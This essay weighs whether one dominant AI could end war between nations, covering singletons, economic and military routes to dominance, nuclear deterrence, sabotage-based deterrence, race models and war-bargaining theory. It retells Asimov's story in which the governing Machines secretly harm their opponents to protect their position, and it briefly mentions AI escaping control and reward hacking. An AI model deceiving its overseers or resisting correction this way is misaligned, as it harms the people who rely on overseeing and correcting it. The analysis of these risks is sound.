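# Unipolar and multipolar AI outcomes: could one dominant system settle conflicts between nations?

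## What unipolar and multipolar outcomes are, and the argument for one dominant AI

A unipolar outcome is a world in which one AI system, or the one body that controls it, is too strong for any other actor to resist. A multipolar outcome is one in which several actors with advanced AI can each resist the others. Some people hope that a single dominant AI could end war between states by deciding or enforcing what happens. Others fear such a system more than the conflicts it would end, and would rather have several powers check one another.

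### Polarity among states and among AIs

The terms "unipolar" and "multipolar" come from international relations, where a pole is a state in the top rank of power. *Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences* (Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth, 2009) gives the usual test, which is that a pole has an especially large share of the resources states use to get their way and excels in every component of strength: population and territory, natural resources, economy, armed forces and the competence of its institutions. Scholars largely agree that the world had four or more poles before 1945, two by about 1950 and only one, the United States, by the 1990s. The test compares a state's power with that of other states. In 2006 the United States accounted for about a quarter of world output and 46% of world military spending, while Britain, the next largest spender, accounted for 5%.

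*Unrest Assured* (Monteiro, 2011/12) describes a unipolar system as one of many legally equal states, with a single great power among them and no authority above them. The other states keep considerable freedom, and some of them, including every other nuclear power, could deter the great power from attacking. If the great power became able to control the external behaviour of all the other states, Monteiro would call it a hegemon and the system a hierarchy instead of unipolar.

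Writers on AI usually have the hierarchy in mind. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* treats "unipolar" and "multipolar" as ends of a spectrum. At the unipolar end, one global authority controls a single superintelligent system and keeps order through surveillance and enforcement. At the multipolar end, many AI agents, people and institutions cooperate under shared rules. Somewhere in between, a few governments each run a national AI project. Political scientists treat the 1990s as the textbook case of unipolarity, but on this usage the world was then closer to multipolar, since Russia or China could have resisted an American attack. Evidence about how the United States behaved as the only superpower therefore concerns a much weaker kind of dominance than the one AI writers discuss. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) apply the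 older political science terms to AI. They write that a state with a decisive advantage in AI could take international relations from anarchy to hierarchy, and that an AI that escaped control might itself end up at the top.

Such an advantage is called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. The source usually proposed is superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. No such system exists yet. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) define a superintelligence as a system that would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years, and would finish in perhaps a tenth of the time. This comparison is useful for judging polarity because a state's strength is largely the strength of a big organisation.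 They also stress that a superintelligence would still face physical and computational limits, and would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful. A dominant AI is one at the centre of a unipolar outcome, whoever controls it.

### The singleton

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the broader term "singleton", which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

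A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a friendly superintelligent machine so powerful that nothing else could thwart its plans. Bostrom's examples also include a moral code that enforces itself. Suppose the code requires its followers to favour one another. Once enough people live by it and can detect cheats, joining is in the self-interest of everyone still outside, and the code spreads until it covers the world. If it prescribes enough to coordinate behaviour across world society, Bostrom counts the code and its followers together as one agency.

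That example shows why "singleton" and "unipolar outcome" are not synonyms. Several AI powers, none able to dominate the others, could in principle bind themselves to a self-enforcing agreement, which would create a singleton without a dominant AI. A singleton also does not have to run everything. Bostrom imagines a superintelligent machine that people would hardly notice day to day, which enforces a few background conditions such as security and leaves people to pursue their own goals. He thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton of some kind. He lists coordination problems that a singleton could solve, as well as dangers if it turned out badly.

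### Counting systems and counting controllers

A principal is a person, company or state on whose behalf an AI acts. The number of AI systems and the number of principals can vary separately, but they are easy to confuse. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, distinguish four cases, in which one or many human stakeholders delegate to one or many AI systems.

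A state that runs a million copies of one model is still a single principal, and if no other actor can resist it, the outcome is unipolar. Genewein and colleagues would go further and allow that millions of interacting instances may make up a single superintelligence. AI is suited to this kind of unity because its owner can copy it exactly, including its memories.

When rival states use the same AI model, whether the world is unipolar or multipolar depends much more on who can shut the model off than on how many systems there are. If each state holds its own copy and can run it against the wishes of the others, the world is multipolar even though every government consults the same software. But if one company or government can cut off the others' access, and they cannot do without the model, the world may be unipolar even if it does not appear to be.

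Several AI companies commanded by one government amount to a single power for any foreign state that cannot resist that government. From inside the country, they look like healthy pluralism because they compete for customers and staff.

Critch and Krueger count an institution as one stakeholder if it is united and organised enough for an AI system to treat it like a single person, but they leave open how to tell when an institution meets that standard. They also expect pressure on arrangements with only one stakeholder or one AI system. Outsiders will want a share in any powerful system, and its creators may disagree about what to do with it. Its owners can earn money by selling copies, and rival laboratories have strong reasons to build their own.

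Rendall and colleagues explain why alignment, the degree to which an AI pursues the goals its principals intend, is hard to secure. Developers train AI systems by rewarding the behaviour they want, but many different goals can produce the same behaviour, and the differences may appear only when the system meets situations unlike those in training. Systems also find ways to earn the reward that their trainers never intended. Even a perfectly aligned AI need not be fair, because if one party to a dispute builds it, it will pursue that party's goals. Rendall and colleagues expect states to demand systems that serve their own interests rather than humanity's. An impartial AI therefore requires principals who want impartiality as well as engineers who can deliver it.

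### Interests, values and power

Nations have conflicts over interests (who gets what), values (what is right) and power (who decides). A peacemaker needs different abilities for each.

Conflicts of interest concern things like water from a shared river, fishing grounds or access to a market. The parties can often split such goods, or one can pay the other to give way, so much of the work of settling these conflicts is calculation. In conflicts of value, two governments may disagree about whether the law should punish blasphemy, or whether a minority has a right to its own state. Payment does not usually change people's minds about what is right, so settling these disputes takes a judge whose standards both sides can accept.

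A state may refuse a generous settlement if it expects its rival to outgrow it, because whoever holds power can later change both the shares and the rules. Rendall and colleagues note that analysts since Thucydides have regarded uneven growth, and the resulting shifts in power, as a cause of war. Removing the fear of being outgrown requires an arrangement that makes future strength matter less, either an authority above both states or a deal that neither can break. A better calculation or a wiser judge would not remove it.

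Most serious disputes contain all three. Taiwan produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, so the United States and China both care who has access to them. The dispute is also about whether a self-governing democracy may refuse union with a state that claims it, and which of the two great powers will set the rules in the region. An AI could divide the chips to everyone's satisfaction without settling the other two questions.

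### Where the idea of a machine ruler came from

People have hoped for a machine above politics for nearly as long as electronic computers have existed. On 28 December 1948, *Le Monde* published an article by the Dominican friar Dominique Dubarle on a "machine à gouverner" (governing machine). Triclot (2010), in *La machine à gouverner*, recounts that the article appeared only weeks after Norbert Wiener's *Cybernetics*, which had prompted it. Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Règne machinal* (2021) reprints the text. Dubarle imagined a machine that would gather information on production and markets and use average human psychology to work out where events were heading. He then extended the idea to a machine that covered every political decision, either for many separate states or for a single world government, which seemed to him much simpler. He thought such a machine might, for better or worse,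 make up for the obvious inadequacy of politicians.

Dubarle's reasoning drew on John von Neumann's game theory. If politics is a game with many players, the machine would make the state the best-informed player in every part of it and the supreme coordinator of all the partial decisions. Everyone else would have to choose between quick ruin and cooperation with the plan, and no outside violence would be needed. But Dubarle also saw that the rules of human affairs change as people react to the results, as Gallup's pollsters had just discovered when Harry Truman won the American presidential election. The game would be stable only if the public were too unaware to react or were willing to leave the play to a privileged few.

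Isaac Asimov's short story "The Evitable Conflict", published in June 1950, is the most famous version of the idea. Reger (2025), in *Political Centralization in the Asimovian Canon*, interprets it in light of the founding of the United Nations five years earlier. The story is set in the 2050s, when four regional governments under a world co-ordinator, Stephen Byerley, have replaced nations, and vast computers called the Machines run economic policy. The stable economy has ended war. Abundance has settled the conflict of interests, and the conflict of values has faded as a result. According to the study guide LitCharts, Byerley explains that the choice between Adam Smith and Karl Marx no longer matters much.

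The plot is about power. The Machines have begun to make small mistakes, and the roboticist Susan Calvin works out that the mistakes are deliberate and that each one harms someone in a movement that opposes the Machines. They have judged that humanity needs them and are quietly protecting their position. Byerley is horrified, but Calvin finds it wonderful that "all conflicts are finally evitable".

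Asimov shared some of the feeling. In a 1987 editorial that Reger quotes, he argued that somebody would govern in any case, either a distant bureaucrat or the neighbourhood bully, and concluded, "I vote for the distant bureaucrat." Much of the appeal of an AI ruler is that it looks even more distant, with no tribe or country of its own. But the world of the story had two large advantages over the real one. Its nations had already merged, so nobody had to fear that a rival would own the Machines, and a built-in law forbade the Machines to harm human beings.

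### The argument in six premises

An argument for one dominant AI cannot assume either advantage. Set out in full, it needs six premises.

1. One AI could become too strong to resist. AI that helps to build better AI might improve so fast that its owner opened a lead no rival could close.
2. It could get there without causing the war it is meant to prevent. Rival states would have to overlook its rise, accept it or lack the means to stop it.
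3. It would then remove the causes of conflict between states. No state could hope to gain by force, and states could rely on bargains that they cannot trust today, because the AI would enforce them.
4. Rival national values can be weighed in a way that it could follow and nations could accept. Such a method has to exist, and those who lose by it have to find it tolerable.
5. People could keep it to that task and correct it. The AI would have to stay aligned, its principals would have to stay honest, and someone would need the means to put an error right in a system that nobody can resist.
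6. No arrangement among several powers would do as well. The fair comparison is with the best peace that treaties, deterrence and rival AIs could achieve together, and not with war.

If all six claims are true, nations would do better under one AI that rules them, or at least referees their disputes, than as armed rivals.

More modest versions of the proposal depend less on some of the premises. Bostrom's barely visible machine, which guarantees security and little else, would have few values to weigh, so the case for it depends much less on premise 4. It depends just as much on premises 1 and 5, because even a system that enforces only a few rules has to be irresistible on the matters it covers and has to stay within them. Rendall and colleagues take premise 1 seriously but draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that because one AI might become too strong for anyone to resist, a race to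 build it endangers everybody, including the winner.

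## Could one AI become dominant without provoking a war?

The first two premises are that one AI becomes too strong for anyone to resist, and that it does so without provoking the kind of war its supporters want it to end. These premises are in tension, because if everyone can see that the leader in AI will soon dominate the rest, its rivals have a strong reason to act while they still can.

### How a lead could become decisive

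AI can help build better AI, so a small lead might keep growing. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, imagine a system that does world-class AI research at about 100 times human speed. Its owner makes 10,000 copies and sets them to work on the next generation, which then works on the one after. Even if progress became only ten times faster overall, ten years of development would fit into one. If the process kept speeding up, it would become an "intelligence explosion", and the system's owner might have superintelligence before anyone else had matched the previous generation.

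The owner would still have to turn better AI into power over other states, through wealth or weapons. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson examines the economic route, which a country could follow without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. Economies have lately grown at a roughly constant percentage rate, so two countries with the same rate keep the same relative size. But once AI and robots can do all the work, a country can turn its output into more labour, which produces more output, and its growth rate may rise. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth this much. He illustrates the effect with the equation Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k is a constant. Under this equation, the larger economy also grows faster. If two countries start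 with outputs of 2 and 1, and k is 0.01 per year, the larger economy grows from twice the size of the smaller to six times its size after 40 years and about 51 times after 49 years.

Trade makes this harder. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if the other three quarters traded freely among themselves, their larger combined economy would outgrow it. The leader therefore needs more than half of world output, alone or with allies. Davidson thinks this is achievable. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. America and its allies together already produce more than half. A sudden break in trade would hurt, since no country can make advanced chips by itself. But if every country's output fell by the same factor, the leader would keep its share and could recover within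 a few years at the new growth rates.

Davidson is much less sure that the leader could stop others from copying it. Countries behind the leader have always grown quickly by adopting technology that others invented. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by selling their systems' advice to foreign manufacturers. If German manufacturers bought it, for example, the new robots would be in Germany. Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a concerted effort to stop technology from spreading. He thinks a small group that had seized power, or a bloc of allies determined to leave authoritarian rivals behind, might make that effort.

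A reader's comment on the LessWrong copy of the essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* suggests that secrets would be easier to keep once AIs had replaced human researchers, because no employee would be left to bribe or to move to a competitor. On this view, even a small nation with a head start of months or years could outgrow everyone else, provided that nobody attacked it or cut off its trade.

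Such a lead could also become permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, and a country that was far ahead when space industry became practical could claim most of the rest. Forethought even considers whether a single company could gain such a lead. If a company acquired $1 trillion of machinery that doubled itself every month, it would have $512 trillion of machinery after nine months, more than the roughly $400 trillion of productive capital in the rest of the world. Davidson first thought such fast doubling unlikely, but later added that it looks more plausible if an explosion in software comes first.

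The military route could be much quicker. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of military advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could, for example, wreck a rival's power grid by cyberattack, but the rival's nuclear weapons would still deter an invasion. With a "strategic monopoly", the leader could also neutralise those weapons, perhaps by tracking every submarine and mobile launcher or by shooting down every missile. Only a strategic monopoly would amount to a decisive strategic advantage over a nuclear power. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, add that the advantage would have to arrive suddenly, because if military AI improved gradually, rivals would have time to build their own.

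### Would nuclear deterrents survive?

The political scientist James Fearon thinks they would. His chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) starts with North Korea, which has a tiny economy and a population 7% the size of America's and 2% the size of China's. Before nuclear weapons, such a state would have been helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. North Korea now deters invasion by itself, and America's enormous advantage in warheads, soldiers and money has not forced it to give up anything important.

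Fearon compares conflict between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win. Conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by running a greater risk of nuclear war, so a weak state that cares enough about the prize can outbid a strong one. Extra wealth or better drones help much less in this kind of conflict, so a lead in AI would not by itself allow one nuclear power to rule another.

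To escape the auction, the leader would need either a first strike that destroyed all of its rival's weapons or an almost perfect defence. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, bombers, mobile launchers and hidden stockpiles at nearly the same moment. It would involve thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody could rehearse it. If an attack took 1,000 independent steps and each worked 99.9% of the time, they would all work only about 37% of the time. Fearon does not see how even a superintelligence could know the odds, since it would have no data from earlier attempts.

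The defender can also keep adapting. It can disconnect its command systems from outside networks, build decoys and choose attack routes by coin toss, which no AI could predict without more information. A state facing a perfect missile shield could smuggle small bombs into the attacker's cities or hide them on the seabed. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to get around missile defences, appears to be partly a response to American work on them. Fearon also reports a colleague's suggestion that, if AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, states could move them to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

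Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine and still be real. Before modern medicine nobody could picture a virus, and people who speculate about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This is a fair warning against certainty, but it is no reason to expect any particular defence to fail. Fearon had complained that policy is hard to discuss sensibly if AI can be credited with any power that physics allows, and that the only rational course would then be to try to destroy all work on such systems immediately. He does concede one exception, which is that nuclear weapons would not save leaders whose minds an AI could control.

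Fearon's argument also applies to fewer countries than it may seem to. Most states have no nuclear weapons and could be unable to resist the leader in AI. Even nuclear powers would need time to build most of the countermeasures he describes. He expects the leader to need time too, because factories and armies have to put an AI's ideas into practice. But if the leader's delays were much shorter than its rivals', deterrence could be weak for a while. His argument is therefore strong if the leader rises to dominance slowly, but weaker if it makes the sudden leap that Katzke and Futerman describe.

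### How large the leads are now

In late 2026, no company or country is close to dominance in AI. Four companies in two rival countries have models within five points of one another on an index of general ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot launched on 23 October, scored 55. According to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 53.

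Kimi is also an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download the trained system and run it themselves. The lag between open and closed models shows how quickly a capability spreads beyond the company that first had it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed models on 3 December and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, estimates the lag at roughly 8 to 10 months on private tests, whose questions developers cannot train on, and 4 to 6 months on public ones. The gap can also change within weeks. By early December, Kimi trailed the best closed models by 11 or 12 points on the Artificial Analysis index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S.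 Model Level* (2026).

People disagree about how much Chinese laboratories owe to distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) describes how American companies tightened their defences against distillation after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. Chinese laboratories then released little of note for two months, and some observers concluded that their progress had depended on copying. Moonshot denies this and credits its own design work. 佘 treats Kimi K3.1 Pro, which improved on K3 despite the new defences, as evidence for Moonshot's side. This evidence is weak because K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026), so it does not show how well Moonshot could build its next model from scratch.

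If distillation matters a great deal, a leader could extend its lead by selling less access to its best models, though it would lose income. Spies could still steal the models.

Computing power is much less evenly spread than model quality. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* reports that in May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the total performance of the world's AI chip clusters and China about 15%. It warns that if AI begins to improve itself rapidly and still needs huge amounts of power and capital, the followers may never catch up. If the leader automated its research four months before anyone else, and progress then ran ten times faster, it would gain 40 months of ordinary progress before the next competitor began to accelerate. Comparisons of released models also cannot show how far ahead a laboratory's unreleased systems are. Today's small gaps between models therefore suggest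 that no one is pulling away yet, but they are poor evidence about what would happen once AI did most of the research.

### What rivals would do as one side pulled ahead

States in competition often face a security dilemma, in which what one does to protect itself makes the others less safe, and their response makes the first less safe in turn. AI makes the dilemma worse because rivals cannot count it as they count missiles. Rendall and colleagues point out that measurements of AI ability are imprecise and often wrong, so two governments may disagree about who is ahead, and each may enter a crisis believing it would win. One of them may also not know that hackers have broken into its systems.

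A state that expects to fall behind may prefer to fight now instead of later. Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's 1995 theory of war, in which rational states fight partly because neither can trust the other to keep a bargain once power has shifted. It concludes that there would be a significant risk of war before superintelligence is developed. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that states and thinkers have considered such attacks before, though neither of their two examples was carried out. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme.

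Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that AI would provoke a war. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and leaders may dismiss it as science fiction until late in its development. The two leading countries both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over what looks like harmless computer research. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government that could see an intelligence explosion under way in a rival country might take a similar risk. The two powers could easily clash over Taiwan because of its chip factories and disputed status.

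This danger remains even if Fearon is right about the weapons, because, as Mueller stresses in the same collection, leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly thinks its rival will soon be able to disarm it has the same motive to strike as if the belief were true. The collection's contributors also disagree about whether speed would help. Kreps thinks the danger lies in a long period before advanced AI arrives, when nobody knows what the others have, so a faster and more open race could be safer. Brundage answers that speed leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety. Either pace makes a peaceful rise harder, since rivals have time to respond to a slow rise and reason to panic at a fast one.

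### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to respond to a bid for dominance with sabotage before they resort to war. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Any state that tries to build a superintelligence to dominate others, or that looks likely to lose control of one, should expect rivals to disable the project. In their account, this threat deters states from trying.

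*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a series of increasingly severe attacks that a state could make on a rival's AI project. Spies first find out what the rival is building. Hackers or bribed insiders can then quietly sabotage its training runs, which are unpredictable enough that the damage may look like bad luck. The next steps are open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power stations, then missile strikes on datacentres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. No one can currently defend an above-ground datacentre against hypersonic missiles. An underground one would take three to five times as long to build and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and a rival could sabotage it during construction.

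They therefore reject an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, because satellites would spot a huge compound in the desert and China would be unlikely to wait for its completion. To keep the standoff stable, they want states to tell one another how they would respond to particular acts, build datacentres far from cities, keep AI chips away from terrorists and allow inspections that separate dangerous projects from ordinary commercial services. AI systems might carry out some of these inspections, since they could check a rival's code and report only whether the code broke the rules.

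Critics doubt that sabotage would deter. Rendall and colleagues say it is unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a determined project, and they cite Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney's essay *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Delaney also expects a significant risk of war, which is consistent with that essay because a frightened state has only more violent options left if sabotage fails. The threat also depends on what Beijing believes. The first premise listed in IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* is that China expects near-total disempowerment if America alone has superintelligence, meaning that the Communist Party would fall or China would cease to be a great power. A government that did not expect this would have little reason to risk a missile strike.

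The comparison with nuclear deterrence also fails on timing, because nuclear retaliation follows an attack that everyone can see, while sabotage has to stop a project in advance, when outsiders can barely measure its progress. A state that acts too early starts a dangerous conflict needlessly, and one that waits too long may no longer pose a threat to the leader. The target would also struggle to deter sabotage by threatening retaliation because, as Mueller notes, an attack may be covert and the attacker unknown.

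If sabotage works as its supporters expect, no state gets a dominant AI on its own, and if it escalates, the attempt to build one causes the war that a dominant AI was supposed to prevent. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last for decades. They see it as a way to gain time and push states towards inspections.

### Why a race may defeat its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman argue that the case for racing to build superintelligence undermines itself. People who want the United States to race, they say, assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational and know what is at stake. If both assumptions are true, China must see an American project as a threat to its survival. It might then prefer a limited attack on datacentres or chip factories to the certainty of being dominated, especially if it thought that the United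 States would not respond with nuclear weapons.

They find three ways a state might avoid this risk. Its adversaries might not understand what superintelligence means, but then they would not be racing either. It might keep the project secret, which is unlikely at the necessary scale. Or its adversaries might hold back because they expect to win, but then the race is close and the United States could lose.

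Dominance would carry other risks even if it didn't provoke a war. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also destroy the state that built it if that state lost control of it. Gaining a decisive lead would require very rapid progress, which would leave little time to make the system safe. If people did keep control, the few in charge would have as much power over their fellow citizens as over foreigners, and liberal democracy might not survive that.

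Katzke and Futerman conclude that the states involved face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather both held back and races only because it fears that the other will. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does best by racing whatever the other does. If fear is the only reason to race, reliable inspection could be enough to stop it. They think inspection is feasible because a superintelligence project would look quite different from ordinary commercial AI. Vaynman and Volpe are more pessimistic about arms control for AI in general, because civilian and military uses are so alike that inspectors would need access to a state's economic and military secrets.

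This criticism applies only to people who accept both assumptions. If a superintelligence gave its owner a large but not decisive advantage, rivals would have less reason to attack, but the AI would not be dominant either. One state might still become dominant peacefully, but only if the rest of the world underestimated the danger until it was too late to act.

Rendall and colleagues name three dangers of a race, which partly overlap with these: the state that starts it may be overtaken, the race may cause a war, or humans may lose control of the winning system, in which case no country wins. They add that the United States may be largely alone in racing. In public, at least, China does not appear to be trying to reach superintelligence first, though it might begin if it became convinced that America was racing. The United States has also loosened controls on chip exports, which is not what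 one would expect from a country in a race. Rendall and colleagues would rather see states share what they learn about alignment, since no country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. The United States similarly told the Soviet Union about the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

### When self-interest favours a pause

In May 2026 a group of philosophers and AI policy researchers put the choice into a formal model. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, consider two states, a Frontrunner and a Laggard, each of which either races towards superintelligence or pauses to make it safe. A state that wins safely gets a payoff of 1. One that loses to a safe rival gets 1 − W, and if the winner's system escapes control, both get −C. The model has four parameters:

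- Δ, the Frontrunner's lead in capability.
- W, the winner's advantage, which runs from 0 (the loser does just as well) to 1 (the winner takes everything).
- C, the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence compared with the value of a safe win. It can be greater than 1.
- σ, uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. The larger it is, the less a lead guarantees victory.

In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a winner that raced has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while one that paused has none. They base the 15% on surveys of researchers. Median estimates of the chance of human extinction are often around 5%, but of more than 2,700 researchers surveyed, between 38% and 51% gave disasters of this magnitude at least a 10% chance. The 15% is an informed guess, and the results depend heavily on it because it also determines how much speed a state gains by racing.

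The stable outcomes, in which neither state would do better by changing its own choice, fall into four "strategic worlds".

| World | What the states do | When it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Both consider a catastrophe so costly that racing is not worth the risk |
| Trust | Both pause or both race | Each would pause if it could be sure of the other |
| Subversion | The Frontrunner pauses and the Laggard races | The Laggard sees a chance to overtake a careful leader |
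| Preemption | Both race | Each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe, most often when they are nearly level |

For two equally capable states with W at 1 and σ at 0.1, the formulas give two thresholds for C. A state whose rival has paused will pause too if C is at least about 1.6, meaning that it considers a catastrophe at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. It will pause while its rival races only if C is at least about 8.9. Both states race below the lower threshold and pause above the higher one. Between the two, the outcome depends on whether each trusts the other to pause. If the loser keeps some of the benefits, so that W is 0.7, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. More uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible also lowers them. A pause is therefore easiest to agree on while the winner would gain less than total domination, which is the opposite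 of what premise 1 requires.

Anyone who takes human extinction seriously might put C far above 8.9. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three in a million chance that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. A 15% risk is 50,000 times as high. Yet they expect officials in a race to accept risks of that order, much as some people in the Cold War said they would rather be dead than Red. Roussel and colleagues believe that governments are becoming more worried, citing expert warnings, opinion polls and the safety institutes that several states have founded since 2023. This evidence shows that officials have heard the warnings, but not that any government would give up a lead because of them.

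Roussel and colleagues list several simplifications. The states choose once instead of responding to each other over time, they know who is ahead, and the race ends as soon as one of them succeeds. The model also omits spying, sabotage and attacks, which matters more for premise 2. The states can only race or pause, so a Laggard can stop a leader only by overtaking it.

### What players did in simulated races

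People who play governments in simulations do use force. "Intelligence Rising" is a role-playing game in which teams represent the United States, China and large AI companies competing to build what the designers call radically transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games and almost 200 hours of play between September 2020 and July 2024. An outside specialist questioned the three senior facilitators about patterns they had seen repeatedly.

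Races often split the players into an American and a Chinese bloc, and the losing side then used military action to stop the other from deploying its system. Cyberwarfare was widespread, and the theft of model weights and research secrets was one of the most common events across the games. Some teams used force before the final stage, mostly over Taiwan, but disrupting the chip supply only slowed AI progress. Several teams often reached the goal at the same time, which produced a multipolar outcome. Premise 1 often failed in these games because rivals kept up with the leader, and premise 2 often failed because they attacked it.

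These are the recollections of people who ran the game, and they don't include a count of how many games ended each way. Players also risk nothing when they order an attack, and the game puts them in a race from the start. The results show that intelligent people in these roles find preventive force a natural choice, but not that real governments would use it. Still, the facilitators became much more worried about a direct military conflict over AI as the years went by.

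Good outcomes almost always depended on coordination between players who had strong reasons to compete. The facilitators came to see an agreement that guarantees the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic states as critical to a good outcome, and they became more willing to accept even a Chinese victory in the race if such an agreement was in place. This guarantee could let one side pull ahead without a war, but the winner would soon be strong enough to break it.

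## Which causes of conflict would a dominant AI remove?

Suppose that one AI has become too strong to resist and that no war broke out while it gained power. According to premise 3, states would then have no reason to fight one another. Whether this is true depends on why states fight now. The most influential answer comes from James Fearon, the political scientist who doubts that AI could disarm a nuclear power.

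### Why war is a puzzle

War destroys lives and wealth, so both sides would do better to agree beforehand to the settlement it would produce. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why sensible governments that consider all these losses would still fight. He accepts that some leaders are irrational and that others start wars whose losses fall on their subjects.

In a simple example, two states, A and B, dispute a prize worth 100. A would win a war with probability 0.6, the winner would take everything, and fighting would cost each side 10. War is then worth 60 − 10 = 50 to A and 40 − 10 = 30 to B, so both sides prefer any peaceful split that gives A between 50 and 70. Fearon calls this the bargaining range. It runs from p − a to p + b, where p is A's chance of winning and a and b are A's and B's costs as shares of the prize. The range is as wide as the combined costs of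 war, so more destructive wars leave more room for a deal. If A were stronger, the range would move up but wouldn't disappear.

Fearon argues that the lack of a world government, often blamed for war, explains why states are able to fight but not why they would choose to when a deal would leave both better off. He considers three obstacles to such a deal: governments hide their strength, they cannot trust each other to keep an agreement, or the prize is impossible to divide.

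### Secrets and bluffs

Each government knows things about its own army, plans and willingness to suffer that its rival does not. Suppose A believes it would win with probability 0.8, while B puts A's chance at 0.4. A will refuse anything below 70 and B anything below 50. Together they want at least 120, so no split of 100 can satisfy both.

They could share what they know, but both have a reason to bluff, because a state that seems stronger or more determined gets a better deal. In 1904 Russia's leaders thought they would almost certainly defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. The Japanese had better spies and knew how much their own army had improved. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and Japan might have ruined its plan of attack by explaining it. In July 1914 Russia told Germany it would not tolerate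 military measures against Serbia. German leaders discounted the warning because they expected what one of them called "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

An AI that could measure every army accurately and publish the results would prevent some of these mistakes. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a reason to doubt that information would be enough. Britain made concessions to Hitler in the 1930s while it was unsure what he wanted. As it learned more, it became more willing to fight, because it found that no concession it was prepared to make would satisfy him. Days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he could not see "any way of accommodating him".

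An AI that enforced peace would remove more causes of conflict than one that only gave governments information. Military secrets would matter much less if no army could gain anything by fighting. But governments would still know better than anyone else how much they wanted whatever was in dispute, and they would have a strong incentive to exaggerate this to an AI that was deciding how to divide it.

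### Promises nobody can enforce

A commitment problem occurs when a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one side cannot trust the other to keep it later. It can cause a war even if neither side has secrets.

Suppose A and B both know that A's chance of winning will soon rise from 0.6 to 0.9, perhaps because A's economy is growing faster. War will then be worth 80 to A, so A will insist on at least 80, leaving B with at most 20. B can expect 30 if it fights now, so it prefers to fight, even though a lasting 60-40 split would be better for both sides. A would promise B its 40, but nothing would force A to keep that promise once it was stronger.

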